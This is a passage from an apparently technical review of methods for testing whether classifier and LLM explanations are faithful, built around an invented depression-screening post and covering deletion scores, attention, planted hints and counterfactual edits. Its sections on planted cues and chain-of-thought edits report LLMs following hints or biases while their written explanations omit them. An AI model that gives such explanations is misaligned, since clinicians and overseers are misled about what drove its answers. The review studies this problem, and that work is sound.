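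Other gradient methods apply the same idea to the numbers that represent each word. A plain gradient fails when the model is very sure of its label. At a probability of 0.99, a small change to any word barely moves the output, so every word scores near zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank input, moving towards the real text in small steps, and adding up the gradients on the way:

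score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the text, x′ is the blank input, f is the model's output, and α is the share of the distance covered. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers that represent it, and the word scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the blank input. DeepLift, a related method, compares each neuron's activity on the text with its activity on a reference input.

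LIME needs only the model's output. It makes many copies of the post with random words missing, gets the model's probability for each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. Because the copies are random, a second run gives slightly different scores.

SHAP scores words using the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. If the words of a post are added to an empty text one at a time, a word's SHAP score is the change in the model's output when that word is added, averaged over every possible order. The 19 words of the invented post have 524,288 possible subsets, so software normally estimates the average from a sample.

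These methods can give different scores without any of them being wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the post a probability of 0.9 if it contains "stopped seeing my friends", "nothing feels worth doing" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. When both are present, deleting one leaves the probability at 0.9, so a method that deletes phrases one at a time scores each at zero. SHAP scores each at 0.4 because it averages over both orders of adding the phrases, and in each order the first phrase raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing.

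### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights often disagree with gradient scores and that very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction. The prediction can easily stay nearly the same if the vectors for "friends" and "nothing" are similar by the time the model mixes them, because moving weight from one to the other then hardly affects the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second set of weights doesn't prove the first set is misleading, especially if a researcher constructed it for a single text and no trained model would have produced it.

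In WellDunn, Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this dispute but say that the earlier studies had no expert explanations to compare with the attention weights. Because WellXplain includes marked evidence, they treat attention as a usable explanation. But even if the attention weights matched that evidence, this wouldn't show that the highlighted words influenced the predicted label.

Mohammadi and colleagues also argue that if a model's attention does not match a physician's assessment, the model must have learned a shortcut. That follows only if attention shows what the model relied on, which is the point in dispute. RoBERTa's overlap score was 0.00, but deleting the marked phrases and checking whether its labels changed would help show whether it relied on them.

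### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced two standard deletion scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales:

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability without the highlighted words

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the highlighted words alone

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use the probability of the label that the model gave the full text. Suppose a classifier labels the invented post "signs of depression" with a probability of 0.91, and its explanation highlights the three symptom phrases. The probability is 0.42 without those phrases and 0.86 with only those phrases. Comprehensiveness is 0.91 − 0.42 = 0.49, so the prediction depended heavily on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is 0.91 − 0.86 = 0.05, so those words alone were nearly enough to produce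 the prediction. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Neither score checks whether the explanation ranked the phrases correctly. A deletion curve does this by removing them in order of importance and plotting the probability after each step. One common summary, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops:

area = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ (probability on the full text − probability without the top k items), for k = 1 to L

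If deleting the three phrases in order lowers the probability to 0.66, 0.52 and 0.42, the area is (0.25 + 0.39 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.28. If the explanation ranked the phrases in reverse order and deleting them lowered the probability to 0.81, 0.61 and 0.42, the area would be 0.22, but comprehensiveness would still be 0.49.

All these scores need a random baseline, because deleting 11 of 19 words would change almost any prediction. The evaluator should delete random phrases of the same lengths, repeat this a few hundred times and average the drops in probability. A comprehensiveness of 0.49 is impressive if random deletions lower the probability by 0.20, but not if they lower it by 0.45. The comparison works better on longer posts, because in a post this short, 11 words picked at random would include about six of the highlighted ones.

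Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used such a baseline when they tested BERT on six sets of film, business and product reviews. They averaged each score over highlights covering from 1% to 50% of the text and divided it by the effect of removing every word. They also reversed sufficiency so that higher is better. On their scale, if a blank text had a probability of 0.30, the invented post's comprehensiveness would change from 0.49 to 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, and its sufficiency from 0.05 to 0.92. Readers therefore need to check which version a paper uses.

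For BERT with ordinary training, comprehensiveness averaged 0.18 for random words, 0.23 for the words with the highest attention, and 0.39 for the words with the highest attention scaled by its gradient. Plain attention was therefore only slightly better than chance at finding the words that mattered, and on one set of product reviews it was no better.

### When deleted text confuses the model

Deleting the three symptom phrases from the invented post leaves "I since I lost my job. I and". The classifier probably saw nothing similar in training, so its probability of 0.42 might reflect the missing symptoms, the broken text, or both. Replacing each deleted word with a mask or unknown-word marker doesn't solve the problem, because a post full of markers is also unfamiliar.

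Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, investigated how far this affects comparisons between models. They took BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks, none of them clinical, and scored the words with integrated gradients. They then replaced words with an unknown-word marker, starting with the most important, until the label changed:

fidelity = 1 − average share of the text masked when the label changes

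The invented post would score 1 − 4/19 = 0.79 if its label changed after four of the 19 words, and zero if the label never changed. The table gives all results as percentages.

| Texts | Macro-F1, BERT | Macro-F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT | Label never changed, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
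| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models had almost the same F1, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. This gap probably doesn't mean that BERT's explanations were more faithful. As the last two columns show, RoBERTa kept its label on 86% of the comments however many words were missing, and each of those comments scored zero regardless of the quality of the explanation.

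The ranking reverses if the calculation leaves those comments out. Average fidelity on the remaining comments is 30.4/0.91 = 33% for BERT and 11.8/0.14 = 84% for RoBERTa. This means that, on average, BERT changed its label after about 67% of the text was masked, and RoBERTa after only about 16%. A likely reason is that about 91% of the comments in this set are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic. RoBERTa probably kept the right label on most of these and changed its label on toxic comments once the offensive words were masked. BERT seems to have started labelling harmless comments toxic when little of the text was left.

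Most posts that a depression classifier screens will belong to the "no signs" class. Deleting words from these posts rarely adds a symptom, although removing "don't" from "I don't feel hopeless" would. Evaluators should therefore report deletion scores separately for flagged and unflagged posts.

An explanation of a positive label can identify the most important words and still score zero, because masking them may not change the label. Crothers and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier labelled positive with 99.1% confidence. Masking the three most important words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered the confidence to 71.7% but did not change the label. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised the confidence to 94.8%, although the only word left was "words".

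Crothers and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of masked and unmasked texts to check how unfamiliar the masked texts were. The representations moved further from the original data as more words were masked. In short film reviews, masking two words moved them far outside the original data. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's representations moved less than BERT's, which may help explain why RoBERTa's labels changed so rarely. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the unfamiliar representations caused any particular label to change.

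A high fidelity score can also mean that a prediction is fragile. Fidelity was 87.9% on film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, compared with 49.1% on unaltered reviews. The attack had made the label depend on a few swapped words, so masking those words quickly changed it back. Likewise, a depression classifier that relied only on the word "depressed" would get a very high score because deleting that word would change its label, while a classifier that weighed several symptoms would score lower.

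Crothers and colleagues conclude that evaluators can use deletion scores to compare different explanations of one model but shouldn't use them to rank different models. For example, an evaluator can reasonably use the scores to choose between LIME and integrated gradients for a particular classifier.

### Making deleted text familiar

One response is to hide random words during training so that the model learns to label texts with gaps. Its reaction to a gap in the test is then more likely to reflect the missing information. This is particularly risky for symptom classifiers, because hiding all three symptom phrases in the invented post while keeping the label "signs of depression" teaches the model to find depression in "lost my job". The deletion scores also apply only to the model trained this way, so a clinic would have to use that model.

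Another response is to delete the highlighted words from all the training and test texts, then train a new model on what remains. If accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions, the highlighted words contained useful information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) developed a recursive version for text, which rescores the remaining words after each round of retraining and deletes more of them. This helps when several words carry the same information, because the first round may remove only some of them.

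Retraining on text with the highlighted words removed avoids testing a model on text unlike its training data, but it also means testing a different model. Suppose the original classifier relied on "lost my job" and its explanation correctly highlighted that phrase. A new model trained without the phrase could learn to use the symptoms and be just as accurate. The explanation would then appear to be wrong, even though it was faithful to the original model.

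Li and colleagues also trained a new model on the highlighted words alone, a test with the same limit. On IMDB film reviews, a classifier that received only 2% of each text, chosen by scaled attention, reached a macro-F1 of 87.9, compared with 91.1 for the full text. The selected words contained most of the information needed to label the reviews, but the result doesn't establish that the original model used them in the same way.

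### Deletion tests on depression classifiers

Two depression classifiers were published with deletion tests in 2026. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (Islam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) combines the probabilities of four encoders and explains the results with LIME. The ensemble was tested on Reddit posts labelled with depression-related emotions and on social media posts labelled with four levels of severity.

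| Task | Top 5 words masked | Top 10 words masked | Top 10 deleted | Top 10 replaced by an unknown-word marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Severity | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Islam and colleagues define these scores as the drop in the model's probability. The emotion posts average about 120 words, so masking ten words removes roughly 8% of a typical post. The table has no scores for masking random words, so a drop of 0.25 is hard to interpret. The second five words also seem to have mattered almost as much as the first five (0.12 and 0.13), which would be surprising if LIME had ranked them well. Scores on the model's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, show a larger difference between the two groups (0.37 and 0.48).

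The choice of replacement changed the emotion score by 0.05, a fifth of its value under masking. Publishing all three versions is good practice because it shows readers roughly how much the method matters. Scores are hard to compare between the two tasks, though Islam and colleagues interpret the higher scores on the emotion task as greater faithfulness. The tasks use different trained models, and posts in the moderate and severe classes of the other task average 191 and 229 words, so ten words make up a smaller share of them.

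A deletion test is also a weak check on LIME because LIME itself scores words by removing them. A good result mainly shows that LIME's linear formula fits the model's behaviour on texts with words missing. Crothers and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one explanation method to validate another.

Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, used SHAP to explain a RoBERTa classifier that also uses information from similar posts by other users. They trained it to separate posts labelled "suicide" from others, with labels based partly on the Reddit community where each post appeared. To test the explanations, they removed the 1, 3, 5 or 10 words with the highest SHAP scores. The fall in the classifier's confidence correlated at 0.89 with the total SHAP score of the removed words.

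If this correlation pools the four settings, much of it may come from the number of words removed. Ten high-scoring words have a larger total score than one, and removing ten usually changes the prediction more. Calculating the correlation separately for each number of words, alongside a random baseline, would show whether SHAP scores identify the posts whose predictions depend most on their highlighted words.

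The test also covers only part of what the classifier uses. The model links posts whose representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and Karthiga and colleagues report that 15–20% of possible pairs meet this threshold. At that rate, each of the 34,811 test posts would have more than 5,000 neighbours. Highlighted words in a post can't show how words in other people's posts affected the prediction. Karthiga and colleagues illustrate that influence with the model's attention weights, but whether attention explains predictions is disputed. They could test the neighbours' influence by removing the most heavily weighted ones and comparing the effect with removing random ones.

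### Stability of the explanation

An explanation can be stable without being faithful. A program that always highlights the first three words of a post is consistent, but its highlights give no information about the model. Stability can mean several things, depending on what the evaluator varies.

The simplest check is to run the same explanation method again on the same model and post. Any difference must be noise in the method. Across five LIME runs, Islam and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.66 between the top ten words for emotion labels, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two runs therefore typically shared eight of the ten words, so a clinician who reran the explanation could see about two highlighted words change. For the rarer emotions, including suicidal intent, the overlap was 0.61.

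Changes in explanations after retraining with a different random seed are harder to interpret, because two models can give the same labels for different reasons, and faithful explanations should then differ. Li and colleagues compared the top quarter of words, by scaled attention, in four BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. The average overlap was 0.36, so two models shared only about half of these words. Karthiga and colleagues report much greater stability, with an average correlation of 0.94 between SHAP scores for the 20 most important words across ten training runs. But if those are the top words for the whole test set, averaging over thousands of posts could hide large differences within individual posts.

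An evaluator can also make a small edit to the post and measure how much the SHAP scores change. Karthiga and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or changed the word order in 100 posts, and the scores changed by an average of 0.023. They consider this a sign of robustness, but whether 0.023 is a small change depends on the size of the scores. If the scores are in units of probability, those for a 100-word post add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.01. A change of 0.023 could then be larger than many of the scores.

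Evaluators who test a model on clinically checked rewrites should compare the highlighted symptoms rather than the exact words, because a paraphrase may not contain the original words. They should also separate rewrites that keep the predicted label from those that flip it. If the label flips but the explanation stays the same, the explanation may omit the reason for the change.

### Whether robustness training makes explanations more faithful

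Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a more robust model would also have more faithful explanations. Their training method, REGEX, has two parts. The robustness part penalises the model when tiny changes to its input numbers alter its output or its loss. The explanation-guided part scores words using integrated gradients during training, masks the lowest-scoring ones, and pushes the model's attention towards the high-scoring ones. The table shows averages over the six review sets, calculated from their detailed results. Higher is better in every column.

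| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, REGEX | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

Scores for DeepLift and scaled attention improved far more than those for random words, so these gains are hard to dismiss. The gains in sufficiency for attention and integrated gradients are less convincing, because sufficiency also rose by 0.15 for random words, apparently because REGEX models keep their predictions better whichever words remain. Comprehensiveness for integrated gradients fell on two of the three sets of Amazon reviews, from 0.25 to 0.17 and from 0.29 to 0.19, although the paper's abstract reports that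 fidelity improved in all settings.

Li and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. These are the comprehensiveness scores on one set of film reviews:

| Training | Scaled attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Explanation-guided part only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Robustness part only | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Both parts | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Nearly all the improvement came from robustness training. Explanation guidance by itself lowered both scores, although it added a little when combined with robustness training. Robustness training may help because a robust model responds more smoothly to changes, so the gradient at the original text better predicts the effect of removing words. REGEX also raised the average overlap between explanations of differently initialised models from 0.36 to 0.49.

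Crothers and colleagues got less consistent results from adversarial training. They trained 32 models, one for each combination of four attacks, four datasets and two encoders. On unaltered texts, fidelity rose by 11 to 82 percentage points for all 16 models trained on the two sets of online comments. For the other 16, trained on film reviews and climate tweets, it rose or fell by less than four points.

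The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different training methods and different scores. The large gains on online comments are hard to interpret, because fidelity there started at 30% or less and the training may just have changed how the models label texts with most of their words missing. Neither study used clinical text. A developer who trains a depression classifier for robustness should measure its explanations before and after training, and check whether scores improve more for the highlighted words than for random ones.

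## Testing whether written explanations match the model's behaviour

Deletion scores suit explanations that highlight words, but a prompted LLM usually writes its explanation in sentences. To test an explanation that cites the invented post's three symptoms, an evaluator has to work out what it implies about the model's behaviour. If those symptoms produced the label, removing them from the post should change the label, while changing a fact that the explanation omits should make little difference.

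A model's written reasons may not have influenced its label, and they may leave out details that did. If the prompt asks for the label first, the reasons can't have influenced it, because the model writes them afterwards. If the prompt asks for the reasons first, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting, they can influence the label but don't have to. The model still has the original text in its input and can base the label directly on that, including on details that the reasons never mention.

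### Planted cues

One test plants a cue that should have no bearing on the label and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model to label a post and explain the label.
2. Ask again with a line added, such as "Hint: the correct label is 'no signs'."
3. Keep the posts whose label changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of their explanations mention the hint.

Suppose the hint changes the label of the invented post, and the new explanation describes only a normal reaction to losing a job. Apart from sampling noise, only the hint can have caused the change, so the explanation is unfaithful even if it sounds sensible.

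Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to this problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one task, they asked LLMs to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation, and added weak evidence about each person that an explanation could cite to hide a choice based on a social stereotype. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Walk the Talk?*. GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job, and it picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it picked the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

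Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, planted hints in 100 medical exam questions and tested three models designed for extended reasoning. These are the results when the hint named a wrong option:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
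| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

An explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that the model followed. Following the hint is not unfaithful in itself, since a user who supplies an answer may know it. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, yet Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other two models did. Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions by keyword, so they may have missed some subtle mentions.

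This result looks worse than earlier evidence on reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that a previous study found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. The results may differ because the researchers examined different text. A model could mention a hint in its long private reasoning but omit it from the short explanation that a clinician reads.

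A planted cue can test whether an explanation is faithful only if the cue changes the label. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. When B was the wrong answer to the test question, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time, so the pattern had almost no influence that the explanations could have omitted. Even if a model's explanations mention every planted hint, they may omit a shortcut that nobody planted, such as the phrase "lost my job".

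### Edits to the chain of thought

If a label depends on the written reasoning, damaging the reasoning should sometimes change the label. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using Claude models. They cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then had the model finish from the altered version. For the invented post, an evaluator could change "the writer avoids friends" to "the writer sees friends most days" and compare the final labels. Paraphrasing instead tests whether the exact wording carries information a reader would not notice.

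Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the reasoning chains of 14 LLMs on four sets of medical questions. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the models changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose slightly in two open models with reasoning training, by 0.5 points in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 points in HuatuoGPT-o1.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, as in stability tests. The models could also still see the question, so they could have noticed a damaged step and solved the problem again. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could manage without that step, but not that it ignores its reasoning in normal use. In a separate comparison, nine of the open models did about as well without any written reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points. These were models of 7 to 14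 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, and larger models may depend more on written reasoning in harder cases.

Xu and colleagues also edited the questions by reversing a word for severity, negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex, then checked whether the new chain mentioned the new detail. The table shows the average for the 11 open models. The study reports 72.9%, 2.9% and a top-row total of 10.5%, and the other two figures follow by subtraction.

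| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main evidence that the chains are detached from the questions. In one case, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", and Llama-3.1-8B clearly misread the question and kept reasoning about the acute form. But two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A faithful explanation doesn't need to mention a detail that makes no difference to the answer, so much of the 72.9% may be harmless.

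The 16.6% of edits where the answer changed but the chain never mentioned the edited detail are more worrying. They make up about 85% of all changed answers. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1, 35.8% of edits changed the answer without the chain mentioning the edited detail, and 7.5% changed it with a mention. Some of these answers may have changed because of the new wording rather than the new fact. A control with harmless edits of the same size would show how many.

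Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and distinguish this from an unfaithful chain, which misdescribes what drove the answer. For example, a model might choose "signs of depression" because of the three symptoms and only then write a chain that lists them. Editing that chain would not change the answer, even though the chain correctly describes what led to it.

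### Concept-level counterfactuals

To check the content, an evaluator has to change the post. A counterfactual is a version of the post in which one fact is different and everything else stays the same. Matton and colleagues used counterfactuals to compare how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts and write the altered questions, then collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. Three quantities follow:

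effect of a concept = Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) / p(y)], averaged over the altered versions

mention rate = share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason

faithfulness = correlation between effects and mention rates across the concepts

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is its probability after the change. Suppose a classifier labels the invented post "signs of depression" with a probability of 0.90:

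| Concept removed | Probability of "signs" afterwards | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 0.50 | 0.51 | 5% |
| Poor sleep | 0.85 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Withdrawal from friends | 0.85 | 0.01 | 90% |
| Anhedonia | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% |

The correlation is −0.99. The explanations cite exactly what a clinician would cite, and almost never mention the fact that mattered most.

Matton and colleagues ran this test on 30 medical exam questions, removing concepts rather than replacing them. Faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models may be due to chance. All three models are also old.

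In one psychiatric question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat despite being underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so this example can't establish a pattern on its own.

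The 50 responses strengthen the method because they let researchers distinguish a real shift in an answer's probability from the usual variation between responses. Generating them takes a lot of computation, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools data on similar concepts across questions to learn more from each response.

### Removing the concepts a model cites

A cheaper test is the one that Bolla and colleagues ran on six LLMs and 150 medical exam questions, in which they deleted the explicit mention of one cited concept at a time. Each model cited five concepts per question, and the score for a question is

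score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

The overall score was 0.233, or 23.3% of cited concepts, but it averaged 0.212 when the original answer was correct and 0.398 when it was incorrect. (Weighting those two scores by the numbers of correct and incorrect answers gives 0.25 rather than 0.233, perhaps because the study averaged in more than one way.)

Bolla and colleagues call the gap between correct and incorrect answers a "correctness paradox". They argue that a model often reaches the right answer through a shortcut and then justifies it with plausible clinical language. Scores were also higher on harder questions, and lower on questions that a model answered more consistently (a correlation of −0.47).

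#### Uncertain answers change anyway

All three patterns have a simpler explanation. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any edit, or with no edit at all. Uncertain answers are also more often wrong, less consistent and more common on hard questions. The score would then partly measure the model's uncertainty.

The study's other results make it possible to check this. Bolla and colleagues paraphrased each question three times and also asked each original question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. If a model gives its most common answer on 73% of runs, two runs will disagree at least 27% of the time, because no answer can match more than 73% of the others. The last column gives this minimum for each model.

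| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | After a paraphrase | After repeating the question (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |

Across the six models, removing a concept that the model had called important changed the answer 23.3% of the time, and paraphrasing the text changed it almost as often (22.5%). Removal had a clearly larger effect than paraphrasing only for DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma. The two rates were almost equal for GLM and MiniMax, and OpenBioLLM changed its answer more often after a paraphrase (51%) than after a removal (28%).

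The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases and may have altered some facts. A paraphrase also rewords the whole question, while a removal changes only part of it. The study doesn't report the temperature used in the removal test, and a lower temperature would produce less noise than the last column suggests. Even so, the 23.3% can't be taken as the share of cited concepts that "genuinely" caused an answer.

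The results at the extremes also suggest noise. On the questions that MedGemma answered least consistently, its score was 0.90, so removing almost any cited concept changed the answer. Random guessing among five options would change the answer 80% of the time. OpenBioLLM, the least stable model, had the smallest gap between its scores on correct answers (0.25) and incorrect ones (0.32), which would be expected if many of its correct answers were uncertain too.

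In the study's worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". The study counts both as causal because the answer changed after they were removed. But neither appears in the case as printed, and both look like the model's own conclusions. If the full question didn't mention them either, there was nothing to remove, and the answer probably changed by chance.

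Two controls would measure how much of the score is noise. One asks the model the unaltered question as many times as the test removes concepts. The other removes as much text as the test does, but only text the model did not cite, which serves the same purpose as the random baseline for deletion scores.

Bolla and colleagues' result on agreement between models needs a similar control. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, which the researchers interpret as agreement without shared reasoning. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%. The overlap between different models was therefore about the same as the overlap between one model's repeated answers, and both may be low largely because the same finding was given different names.

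#### A similar test on newer models

Afolabi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced the quoted text in the question with "REDACTED", one quotation at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls this method the closest existing solution to the clearest gap in the field.

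Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they take as a sign that many of the reasons were unfaithful. This result depends on how they counted, because they calculated harm as a share of the questions a model had answered correctly and improvement as a share of those it had answered incorrectly. GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and only eight incorrectly. The published figures imply that a removal spoiled about 5% of its correct answers and repaired about a third of its incorrect ones, or roughly five answers harmed and three improved. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The high repair rate is again to be expected if the answers were uncertain.

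### Redundant evidence

Noise makes a removal score too high, but redundancy can make it too low. For example, if a classifier needs any two of the invented post's three symptoms, removing just one doesn't change its answer. Redundancy could also help explain why correct answers scored lower in Bolla and colleagues' study, since a text usually contains more evidence for a correct answer than for an incorrect one.

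Removing groups of symptoms can distinguish redundancy from unfaithfulness. Suppose three classifiers all label the invented post "signs of depression" and cite the same three symptoms. The first gives that label if any two of the symptoms are present, the second uses only poor sleep, and the third uses only the job loss.

| Removed from the post | Uses any two symptoms | Uses only poor sleep | Uses only job loss |
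|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Signs | No signs | Signs |
| Withdrawal | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| Anhedonia | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| Sleep and withdrawal | No signs | No signs | Signs |
| Sleep and anhedonia | No signs | No signs | Signs |
| Withdrawal and anhedonia | No signs | Signs | Signs |
| All three | No signs | No signs | Signs |

If the evaluator removed only one symptom at a time, the classifier that uses any two symptoms and the classifier that uses job loss would both score zero. Their explanations would look equally unfaithful, although one is accurate and the other is false. Removing symptoms in pairs distinguishes the two classifiers. It also exposes the classifier that uses only poor sleep, because its label stays the same when the other two symptoms are removed.

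Three cited symptoms can be removed in seven different combinations, and five in 31. To save queries, an evaluator can start by removing everything the model cited. If the label stays the same, the explanation has probably left out something important. If the label changes, the evaluator can restore the symptoms one at a time, in different orders, to see when the original label returns. For each combination tested, the evaluator also needs a control that removes the same length of uncited text.

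Bolla and colleagues found that removing symptoms changed the answer 19.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any category, compared with 31.8% for anatomy. They advise clinicians to be cautious about explanations that rely on symptoms. But symptoms often occur in clusters that point to the same answer, so they could also rank lowest because the remaining symptoms still support that answer. This matters for mental health, where nearly all the evidence consists of symptoms.

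The edits also need checking, since a rewrite that removes poor sleep might also soften the low mood. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used a suitable rule for editing short patient descriptions, keeping an edit only if the intended concept had changed and no more than one or two others had. When an edit failed, the LLM received feedback and tried again, up to five times. To remove sensitivity to light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", it could write "I feel a strong headache since this morning." Even this edit adds when the headache began, so a clinician should review a sample of the edits. The model under test also judged which concepts had changed, so an evaluator who wants an independent check should use a different model to judge the edits.

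### Asking the model what would change its answer

An evaluator can also ask the model to propose an edit rather than choosing it themselves. For the invented post, the model might write that it would have answered "no signs" if the author had been sleeping well. The evaluator makes that change, submits the new post in a fresh conversation and checks whether the label is now "no signs".

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven LLMs this way. In one task, the models predicted heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, then altered the patient's details to reverse their own prediction. Only 1,936 combinations of these details were possible, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the smallest change that reversed its prediction.

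Without further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that reversed their predictions but were far larger than necessary. The changes proposed by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reversed its prediction every time, but on the heart-disease task they overshot the smallest workable change by an average of half the full range of the data, and 34% of them described the most extreme patient possible. Similarly, rewriting the invented post as a cheerful one would change its label without showing a clinician which symptom mattered.

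When the instructions asked for the smallest change, the models often made one that was too small to work. On an income-prediction task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest workable change only 15% of the time. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the models' own labels. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. These results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. A film review's label is easy to reverse by replacing "terrible" with "great". Nobody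 can list every possible edit to free text, so the study couldn't rule out that a smaller edit would have worked.

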